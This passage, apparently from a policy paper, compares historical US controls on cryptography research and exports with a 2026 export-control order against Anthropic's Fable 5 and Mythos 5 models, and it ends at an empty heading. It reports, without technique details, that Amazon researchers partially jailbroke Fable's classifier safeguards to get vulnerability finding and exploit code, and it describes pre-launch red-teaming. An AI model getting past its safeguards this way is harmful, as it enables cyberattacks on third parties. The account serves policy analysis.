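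The executive order on classification covers a wider range of subjects, but only information that the government owns, produces or controls. It would apply to research that a developer did for the Pentagon under a classified contract. It might also apply if the government acquired control of the company, but classification would then be a result of seizure rather than a substitute for it. A president could rewrite the order to claim private research, but an executive order alone has little power over people who have never worked for the government or signed a secrecy agreement. A developer would argue, as the steel companies did in 1952, that only Congress can grant such a power.

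Patent secrecy orders don't cover trade secrets. If officials want a company to withhold a discovery about encryption, for example, they generally have to ask, unless another law, such as an export control, applies.

Under present law, the government therefore can't do what Andreessen described, except to research that is nuclear or that it already controls. Congress could write an AI version of the 1954 Act, but the government would find it harder to defend in court than the original. In 1979 the government justified the born secret doctrine by citing its monopoly over nuclear materials. It has never had a monopoly over AI, and researchers in many countries already know most of the mathematics.

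## Cryptography: export controls and prepublication review

According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), the NSA's new director in the late 1970s, Admiral Bobby Inman, tried to get a cryptography bill drafted along the lines of the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress had passed to control nuclear secrets. The draft would have let a new board restrict sensitive work on cryptography for up to five years, and violators could have gone to prison. But Congress was trying to free American companies from Pentagon limits on trade, and the bill made no progress. The agency had to rely on export law and persuasion instead.

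### How a rule about foreigners reached American lecture halls

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Codebreaking helped the Allies win the Second World War, and the United States later put encryption equipment on its Munitions List, along with tanks and missiles. Anyone sending a listed item abroad needed a licence from the State Department.

Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, explains why officials also worried about research papers. Published research could give foreign governments codes that the NSA would struggle to break, alert them to weaknesses in the codes they already used, or help them attack American ones. Because code machines stay in service for a very long time, one published discovery could cut short decades of use. In 1982 some American equipment dated from soon after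 the war, and the NSA was working on machines meant to last through 2030.

The licence rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), covered equipment and "technical data", meaning information about how to design, build or use a listed item. Giving a foreigner such information could count as an export even inside the United States, so a seminar with one foreign student might require an arms licence.

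In May 1978 the government's own lawyers advised President Carter's science adviser that requiring a licence to publish cryptographic ideas would be unconstitutional without meaningful safeguards (Office of Legal Counsel, *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*). They objected again in 1981, according to the Office's *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984). They accepted that a company might need a licence to help a foreign firm develop sensitive technology. But the rules could also cover a university lecturer, or an engineer who discussed theory with foreign friends at home, and the lawyers thought the government could not normally require such people to get permission to speak. In 1984 they still saw serious constitutional problems in a revised draft.

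Officials kept requiring licenses for technical data anyway. The requirement might well have failed in court, but it could still frighten a researcher who couldn't afford to challenge it.

### The letter to the engineers

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a key. The next year Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT turned it into a practical system, RSA.

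In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, the engineers' society that had published Hellman's work. He warned that its articles on cryptography, and papers planned for a conference that October, might break the arms export rules. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters at Science discovered that he worked for the NSA. Inman denied that the agency had tried to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

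Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether he could go ahead. Schwartz thought publication was legal, but warned that if a court disagreed, the university could not pay Hellman's fine or go to jail for him. He also advised against letting two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, present their own papers. They wanted to speak anyway, then changed their minds after talking to their families. At the conference they stood on stage while Hellman presented their papers, and the government took no action.

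Rivest and his colleagues at MIT had offered a copy of their RSA report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and received 7,000 requests. They delayed the mailing for some months while the university's lawyers considered the legal risk.

Meyer's letter therefore delayed some copies and changed who spoke, but the results still reached the public. Researchers who wanted to avoid trouble had little guidance. Hellman had earlier asked NSA staff which topics to avoid, and they refused to tell him, perhaps because a list would have revealed what the agency could do.

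### Voluntary review of papers

Inman visited Berkeley, Stanford and other centres to find out why academics cared so much about codes. He learned that they were trying to protect commercial computers, a problem the NSA had barely noticed. The visits helped start negotiations, but the agency was also trying to influence research through grants.

In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote to the National Science Foundation that publishing the results of research proposed by Adleman and Rivest would seriously harm national security. He suggested that the two researchers ask the NSA for money instead. Adleman feared that NSA funding would lead to classification. The foundation gave him a grant that December, but its terms required him to hold back any results that might need classification for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them. MIT objected to the same condition for Rivest, whose grant did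 not arrive until September 1981, 13 months after Inman's letter.

The American Council on Education, a universities' association, had meanwhile set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included the NSA's general counsel. The group considered compulsory review of all cryptography papers but rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearances and couldn't judge how much secrecy was necessary. In February 1981 it proposed a voluntary system. Authors would send a manuscript to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal, and the agency would promptly return it with any requests for changes, explained as fully as it could. An author who disagreed could ignore the request or appeal to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. George Davida, whose encryption device had received a secrecy order in 1978, cast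 the only vote against the proposal, fearing that the system would become compulsory.

The available counts suggest that the NSA objected to few papers. Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* gives a lower early total of papers than Wallerstein but the same number of objections. An NSA spokeswoman put the approval rate at about 93 percent (Markoff 1989, *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*).

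| Date | Papers submitted | Papers the NSA challenged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | About 46 | 2 | Wallerstein |
| 1982 | 35 | 2 | Landau |
| January 1988 | More than 500 | "A small number" | Landau |
| August 1989 | Not stated | About 7 percent | Markoff |

If the 7 percent rate had applied to the first 500 papers, the agency would have challenged about 35. Authors resolved the first two cases to everyone's satisfaction, but Landau reports that at least one researcher later withheld work at the NSA's request. Some computer scientists also told her that even voluntary submission had a chilling effect. The counts don't show how large that effect was, because they leave out people who avoided the subject. Overall, Landau judged in 1988 that the community's early fears of suppression had not come true.

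The arrangement made it easier for the NSA to follow research, as Landau points out, because researchers sent in their papers. It also gave academics an ally. In January 1987 the Army obtained a secrecy order on a method that Shamir and two Israeli colleagues had invented for proving one's identity without revealing any secret information. They had already lectured on it in Israel, Europe and the United States. American computer scientists telephoned the NSA, and within two days the government lifted the order. The agency would not comment, but Shamir publicly thanked it for its help.

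Two years later Xerox held back a paper on fast software encryption by Merkle, who by then worked there. Xerox had shown the paper to officials while seeking an export licence for a program, and said the NSA had asked it not to publish. John Gilmore, a computer consultant who obtained a copy from a reviewer, sent it to more than 8,000 computer sites around the world. Gilmore told Markoff that Xerox had been afraid of harming its business with the agency. Xerox called the delay a business decision, and the NSA said it had no record of reviewing the paper. If Gilmore was right, the case is a fairly clear example of a chilling effect, since Xerox held the paper back even though the agency had no legal power to stop publication. It also shows how applying for an export licence could expose a company to pressure about its research.

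The NSA never entirely trusted voluntary review. Because journals received papers at the same time as the agency, officials worried that a "blockbuster" result could slip through. AI discoveries about encryption revived that risk in 2026. Corrigan-Gibbs reports that the system lasted about a decade and collapsed as uses for cryptography multiplied. Wallerstein had warned that it would be hard to copy in other fields. Cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA had the expertise to judge them. An agency couldn't review all AI research this way, but there are few enough frontier developers that it could review their system cards.

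### IBM's silence about DES

IBM kept quiet about a much more important discovery. It had designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 and banks came to rely on. IBM and the government published the cipher but not the reasons for its design. Because the NSA had advised IBM, many people suspected that the agency had planted a secret weakness in it.

Coppersmith, one of the designers, gave the explanation 17 years later in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). He writes that by 1974 the team knew of a powerful method now called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker gets the target's machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a known way. DES mixes both messages with the same key, which leaves the difference between them unchanged, so the attacker can follow the difference without knowing the key.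 The cipher then runs the messages through lookup tables called S-boxes, which alter the difference. If some alterations are much more likely than others, the attacker can predict how the difference will change through the cipher, look for pairs that seem to have changed that way, and use them to work out parts of the key.

IBM therefore chose tables in which any given change to the input produced the same change in the output for at most 8 of the 32 possible pairs, so an attacker's prediction for one table would be right at most a quarter of the time. Assuming the tables are independent, predictions for ten of them would all be right at most about once in a million tries. When Eli Biham and Shamir later rediscovered the method, their best attack on DES still required the target to encrypt about 160 trillion chosen messages.

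After discussions with the NSA, IBM withheld the reasons for its design because they would have revealed a method of attack that worked against many other ciphers. If IBM had published them, the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries. Outside researchers began publishing the method only around 1990.

The critics were wrong about the tables but had good reason to distrust the NSA. Corrigan-Gibbs cites declassified documents showing that the agency tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and that the two compromised on 56. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the compromise left an attacker with 1/256 as many keys to try as a 64-bit key would have. In 1979, Inman had called the accusation that the agency weakened DES "totally false".

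Coppersmith says IBM kept silent out of concern for national security and doesn't mention any fear of punishment, so the silence isn't clearly an example of a chilling effect. It still left the public worse informed for about 16 years. Designers elsewhere had to build ciphers without knowing about the attack, and researchers used the attack to break FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. The silence also made a well-designed cipher look suspicious. An AI developer that withholds a result at the government's request could expect similar distrust, even if it had nothing discreditable to hide.

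### PGP, and three lawsuits about code

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors spent about three years investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. He had to pay lawyers and faced possible prison, but the investigation also made PGP famous. MIT Press published the program's source code as a printed book in 1995. Books were exempt from the export rules, so volunteers in Europe could later rebuild a newer version legally by scanning its printed source code.

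Three other people challenged the rules in court. One was Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, who had asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish an encryption method called Snuffle. According to Quimbee's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, officials told him he needed one to publish in any form, including on paper, though they later dropped the claim about paper. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Marilyn Patel became the first judge to hold that source code is speech in April 1996, and that December she held that the arms rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. But in *Memorandum and Order*, she rejected the arguments that the definition of "export" was too vague and too broad.

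The government had just moved non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. In 1997 Patel ruled against the Commerce rules too, and in May 1999 a federal appeals court in California agreed. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that the rules let officials "restrain speech indefinitely with no clear criteria for review". She also found that scientists "have been effectively chilled" (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*). But in September the court withdrew her opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case (Hug, 1999, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*). The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and in 2003 Patel dismissed the rest of the case because Bernstein no longer had standing to sue.

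Phil Karn, an engineer, challenged the rule that treated code on disk differently from code on paper. In 1994 the State Department told him that he could freely export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, but would need a licence to export a disk containing source code printed in the book. A federal judge in Washington ruled against Karn in March 1996. The judge assumed that code was speech, but reasoned that the government was regulating what the disk could do, not the ideas on it. He also held that courts could not review the decision to classify the disk as a munition. An appeals court sent the case back after control of encryption exports moved to the Commerce Department. The government's lawyers still argued, in a *Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, that Karn's programs needed a licence, but the later change in the rules made the dispute moot.

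The third plaintiff, Peter Junger, taught law in Ohio and wanted to put encryption code on his course website. Officials allowed him to export a printed chapter containing code but said that an electronic copy could need a licence. A district judge held that encryption code wasn't expressive enough for constitutional protection. Martin (2000) reversed that decision for an appeals court in *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce*, comparing source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. Because code can also make a computer do something, the government may restrict it more readily than an essay, but the government must show that the harm is real and that the restriction would reduce it. Martin sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new rules, without deciding whether national security justified restrictions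 on encryption.

Junger's is the only one of the three cases in which an appeals court ruling that source code is speech still stands, and that ruling binds courts in just four states. None of the cases settled how dangerous code must be before the government can require permission to publish it.

### Weakened products

Software companies had to weaken their products' encryption to get export approval. In *The NSA Papers*, Abernathy (1992) published written answers from the NSA describing talks with a software trade association about faster export approval for mass-market programs. The talks led to a deal that let companies easily export encryption with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough that in 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used spare computer time to break a message from Netscape's export browser in about eight days.

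Netscape also offered Americans a 128-bit version, but many companies didn't want to maintain two products and sold the weak one to everyone. The controls therefore reduced security inside the United States, where using strong encryption was always legal. In 1996 Lotus compromised by giving foreign customers of its Notes software 64-bit keys and giving the NSA 24 of the bits, so the agency had to guess only the other 40.

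After the rules were gone, software kept the old export modes so that new programs could still communicate with old ones. In March 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK, which let an attacker on the network make a vulnerable browser and a server use 512-bit RSA keys, the old export limit. By then anyone could crack such a key in hours on rented computers. A University of Michigan team found in scans that 36.7 percent of web servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted these keys, as did 9.6 percent of the million most popular domains.

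Two months later David Adrian and colleagues disclosed Logjam, a similar attack on the key-exchange method that Diffie and Hellman had invented. It affected 8.4 percent of the top million domains and 3.4 percent of all sites that browsers trusted. These figures count exposed servers, whether or not attackers broke into them. Still, a 1990s restriction aimed at foreigners was endangering Americans 15 years after the government abandoned it.

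An AI developer under similar controls might sell foreigners a deliberately weakened model. The developer could accurately report low scores in that model's system card without disclosing anything about what its best model could do.

### How much did the controls suppress?

The controls held back products much more than ideas. Diffie, Hellman and the RSA team published their work, and so did Shamir, with delays of months at most. Civilian cryptography kept advancing despite the restrictions, according to a 1981 contractor report for NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. In 1989 Davida complained to Markoff that the United States led the world in cryptographic research "but we have no products". Davida, a committed opponent of the NSA, was exaggerating, since American firms did make DES chips, but the contrast was broadly right.

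Some work also moved abroad. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, ran the project from Canada, where they could distribute strong encryption freely. Debian, a version of Linux, kept its encryption software on servers outside the United States. In 1999 RSA Data Security, the company founded to sell the MIT team's invention, set up an Australian branch and hired two local programmers who had written a widely used encryption library. American programmers who wanted to contribute to such projects had to worry that sending code to a foreign colleague might count as an export. Nobody has measured how many gave up, and the best-known cases all involve people who were willing to fight.

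The government had a reasonable case for the controls. It was trying to protect a real source of intelligence, and it couldn't prove the value of that intelligence publicly without revealing to its targets which codes it had broken. In Abernathy's document, the NSA said it approved over 90 percent of the encryption exports the State Department referred to it. It also said it knew of no American firm that export rules had prevented from making strong encryption or using it in the United States. Both statements could be true and still leave out much of the controls' effect, because companies weakened products before applying or never applied.

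The government also stood to gain from slowing the spread of encryption, even if it couldn't stop it. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign countries adopted the new methods much more slowly than he had feared, which he attributed to a lack of demand. The export controls may also have slowed adoption. But Inman had also come to share Hellman's worry about weak civilian security, citing the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter. He said that with hindsight he would have asked how quickly researchers could make strong encryption available to protect companies as well as the government.

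### Why the controls gave way, and whether AI is different

The government loosened its export controls on encryption in stages. In 1996 it moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department and let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for officials to recover keys. It relaxed the limits further in 1998. In January 2000 it allowed exports of ordinary commercial products with keys of any length after a single review, and let people post publicly available source code online if they notified officials.

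Commercial demand was probably the main cause. Online shopping and banking needed strong encryption, and American software companies were losing foreign customers, who could buy elsewhere and didn't want a version that the NSA could read. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong methods. The controls were also becoming harder to defend on technical grounds. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a DES key in under three days.

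The courts added pressure, but it is hard to say how much. The White House announced the final relaxation of the controls in September 1999, four months after Bernstein won on appeal. But no court permanently struck down the controls, and the new rules gave companies far more than Bernstein had asked for.

Commercial demand for AI models is at least as strong as it was for encryption, and frontier developers have as much reason as Netscape did to want foreign customers. But foreign supply is weaker than it was for encryption. A competent programmer anywhere could turn a published cipher into a working product, while training a frontier model takes enormous computing power as well as skill. Chinese companies publish the weights of capable models, so foreign customers can find substitutes, though not necessarily ones as good as the models the United States withholds. Export controls on AI could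 therefore last longer than those on encryption did, especially for models that run only on the developer's own servers, where someone like Gilmore would have nothing to copy.

The court rulings also offer AI models less protection than source code. Martin relied on the fact that programmers read source code to learn from each other, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. Printing the weights to use the exemption for books would be impractical, because a trillion weights at 500 a page would fill two billion pages. A system card is ordinary prose, so a court would be much more likely to protect it than the model. But an official who can't stop a developer from publishing a warning can still restrict exports of the model the warning describes, as the US government did with Anthropic's models in 2026.

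## The 2026 export-control order against Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before letting any foreigner use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone, three days after Fable went on sale. Two months earlier, Anthropic had warned the public about the first Mythos model's hacking ability. The episode is therefore the closest thing to a real test of whether a warning invites state seizure, which here meant losing the right to distribute a product.

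### From the April warning to the June shutdown

Anthropic announced the restricted release of Mythos Preview on 7 April as part of Project Glasswing, a programme that used the model to defend important software. Anthropic had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government initially wanted the model. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it, and news outlets reported around then that the NSA and NASA were starting to use it.

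On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went only to trusted Glasswing partners. Fable 5, for the general public, was the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look like cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, outside firms and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch. None of them found a "universal" jailbreak, a way past the safeguards that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic had said at launch that probably no developer could make a model immune to jailbreaks.

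Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and provides it with computing power, then found a partial one. Its researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Cai and Haslett (2026) report in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with the White House on 11 June. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told them that the company was answering a request for feedback. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* adds that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

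The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June. Its restrictions applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. By about ten o'clock that night, users had lost access to Fable. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which let "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 but left the restrictions on Fable in place. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after it was withdrawn.

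### Two accounts of the same Friday

Both sides agree that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable and that it didn't. They disagree about how much time and information the company had.

Officials told Cai and Haslett that they had spent a frantic 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model voluntarily. Amodei had several tense calls with officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the White House cyber director. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, by then outside the government, wrote on 13 June that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model and that Amodei had declined. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, quotes the White House as calling the order "a last resort".

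A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no further details. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reports the same deadline, citing a person close to the company. Anthropic says that the letter gave no specifics either, and that the company received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

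These accounts can be reconciled if officials spent the morning on the telephone without sharing technical evidence, then set the 90-minute deadline at one o'clock. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later said the controls came within two hours of Anthropic's refusal. That would put the refusal after about 3:20 p.m., so the two sides were probably still talking after the deadline passed.

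They also disagree about what happened before the launch. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release date several times and heard no objection. A Lawfare article that faults Anthropic for dismissing the concerns cites an official who said the administration had asked for a delay and Anthropic had refused.

On the technical question, most of the public evidence favours Anthropic. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. These are Anthropic's own tests, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. CyberScoop's *US lifting export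 control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also describes the demonstrated capabilities as nothing new.

The government published neither its order nor its evidence. On 18 June a bipartisan group of House members asked why the government had issued the order and whether rival companies should expect the same treatment (Duncan 2026, Washington Post).

Officials reasonably replied that their concern went beyond these particular flaws. If one trick could get past the safeguards, a better one might reach the abilities that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos, and attackers might find it first. By one account, the company's attitude mattered more than anything Fable had done. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

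### What Anthropic agreed to

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic accepted a set of security commitments. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, although it interrupts harmless programming work more often. The company made four commitments:

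- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, government testers will get expanded early access to both the models and their safeguards, with help from Anthropic's staff.
- Anthropic will tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and will show them its reports on threats before it publishes them.
- It will set up teams for joint research and give the government computing power.
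- It will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary industry standard.

Anthropic describes the list as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, so the government may have gained less from the order than it appears. Still, the terms give officials more information. Seeing threat reports early gives them a chance to object, as the NSA had with cryptography papers in the 1980s, but they can't veto publication. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", although no federal statute requires a developer to get approval for a model. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

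### The legal grounds

Commerce relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act authorizes interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

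The department imposed the requirement through an is-informed letter, which takes effect immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials had fairly regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Lawyers found this letter novel because of what it covered.

Export rules define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Instructions for making a missile part, for example, are technology because they are needed to produce that part. Mayer Brown points out that the letter never identified the item for which Fable and Mythos were supposedly needed. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 would have controlled model weights, but not models as such, and the Trump administration had announced that it would rescind that rule.

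The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export. A customer who uses Fable sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, but the weights never leave the servers. The department had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on its website, that remote use of software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that House members thought the department lacked the power to control it.

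The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the order applied to every foreigner, so it restricted a British accountant who used Fable for spreadsheets as much as a Chinese intelligence officer.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, nevertheless thought the legal framework plausible. If a model tells a foreigner something needed to use controlled cyberattack software, that answer might count as exported technology. A ban on all foreign use would then depend on whether Anthropic's safeguards could stop such answers, which the two sides disputed. The model weights fit the statute better, but controlling only the weights would hardly affect customers. It would mainly shut out Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

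Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers sued. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, a litigation technology company with employees in Canada, filed suit on 23 June. It had built its platform on Fable. Legion argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It dropped the suit once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by its law firm, Spencer Fane. The government therefore withdrew the order without a court ruling against it, and it could send another developer the same letter.

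### Was Anthropic's warning the cause?

The day after the order, Sacks used Anthropic's own warning against it. *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he wrote that "Fable is Mythos with guardrails", so anyone who got past the guardrails would have Mythos. He added that Anthropic had promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon and, according to Tom's Hardware, accused the company of lobbying for regulation on that basis. "Cyberweapon" was Sacks's summary, and he has used similar language about Mythos himself, but Anthropic had said that the model was too dangerous for general release.

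The timing suggests that the warning didn't trigger the order. The order came nine weeks later, and in the meantime agencies were trying to get access to Mythos. Then in June, Anthropic released a version to the public, Amazon reported a way around the safeguards, and Anthropic declined to withdraw the model. A senior official quoted by Fox Business blamed the order on Anthropic's reaction to the concerns (Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

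The belief that Mythos was dangerous still seems to have been necessary for the order. Officials left other models alone, even though those models could do everything Fable did in Amazon's report. One official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. If that explanation was sincere, officials were reacting to what they thought lay behind Fable's safeguards, and a similar report about an ordinary model would have been a routine matter for its developer to fix.

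Officials based that belief on more than Anthropic's public statements. The company had also briefed them privately, and some agencies had reportedly used the model. If Anthropic had briefed officials but said nothing in public, the officials would probably have acted much the same way. If it had told nobody and sold Mythos as an ordinary coding assistant, the government would have known less in April, but customers would soon have noticed what the model could do to software. Therefore, pL in the decision rule for understating was probably not much lower than pH.

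Anthropic's warning helped the government justify the order. Mayer Brown writes that the models' reported offensive capabilities gave the finding of an unacceptable risk a factual basis in the public record, and Anthropic had supplied much of that record. The warning also contributed to the alarm behind the order, but the immediate cause was a dispute over whether to withdraw a product.

Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* instead connects the order to fears that China had gained access to Mythos. If that was the real reason, the dispute over Fable's safeguards mattered less than it seemed. Another Axios article, recommended by Willison (2026), attributes the order to personality clashes between Anthropic and the administration. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, while Sacks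 insisted that it had nothing to do with earlier disputes. Officials could have been worried about the model and also quicker to see defiance in a company they already disliked.

The order changed what Anthropic had reason to emphasize. In April the company explained how dangerous its new model was, but on 12 June it said that Fable had found only minor vulnerabilities, which other models could find too. That seems to have been true, but a developer fighting an export order has an interest in making its product sound ordinary.

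Anthropic kept warning, however. Two days before the order, Amodei had called Mythos the "emblematic example" of the threat from frontier models and asked for mandatory outside testing, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. When it announced Fable's return, it still described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws.

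### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon began with a contract. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to serve the Pentagon without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.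 Hegseth then imposed the supply-chain label and the ban on military contractors' dealings with the company. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

Anthropic sued on 9 March, and Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the measures on 26 March. On 27 August she granted Anthropic judgment on most of its claims. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused a statute about adversaries who might sabotage military systems. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

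The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin was not persuaded, partly because the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years without complaint. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael was still emailing Amodei about a contract and wrote that "we are very close here". The government appealed against Lin's March injunction, but that appeal was on hold until the federal appeals court in Washington ruled on a related case. The dates and emails she assembled are informative however the higher courts treat her legal reasoning.

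The dispute arose from a refusal, not a capability warning, so it is mainly evidence about whether officials will punish a developer for speaking publicly, and on Lin's reading they did. Amodei was also reporting Claude's limits honestly when he told the Pentagon and then the public that current AI wasn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. A developer hoping for military contracts might conclude that it should keep such doubts private.

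Lin also found that the measures would "chill a person of ordinary firmness", a legal test based on a hypothetical speaker, and the government did not dispute this. The evidence about real speakers came from 38 employees of AI companies, who told the court that the measures were discouraging professional debate, and from trade associations whose members feared similar treatment. Anthropic itself announced Mythos less than six weeks after Trump's ban, when it would have had good reason to stay quiet if it feared attention.

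### The request to OpenAI

The government was much gentler with OpenAI, which launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic. OpenAI had shown officials what the models could do and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Mayer Brown quotes the announcement without naming the developer, and reports that the company called the limited release a "short-term step" and expected a wider one within weeks.

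| | Pentagon dispute | Fable and Mythos order | GPT-5.6 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer did | Refused two uses and criticized the Pentagon in public | Warned about Mythos, released Fable, declined to withdraw it | Showed officials the models before release |
| What the government did | Threatened compulsion, then banned the company from federal business | Required a licence for any foreign use | Asked for a limited first release |
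| What the developer lost | Government customers and some contractors | Nearly all use of two models, for up to 19 days | A wide launch, for an expected few weeks |
| Role of a capability warning | None | Part of the justification and the alarm | A private preview preceded the request |

OpenAI's case is in some ways better evidence than Anthropic's that disclosure leads to state action. OpenAI temporarily lost some of its freedom to choose customers, and since it had not defied anyone, officials were presumably responding to its models' abilities. But it's unclear whether silence would have helped. The executive order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary process for showing models to the government, and after what happened to Fable, skipping it would have been a considerable risk.

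### What a rival developer could infer

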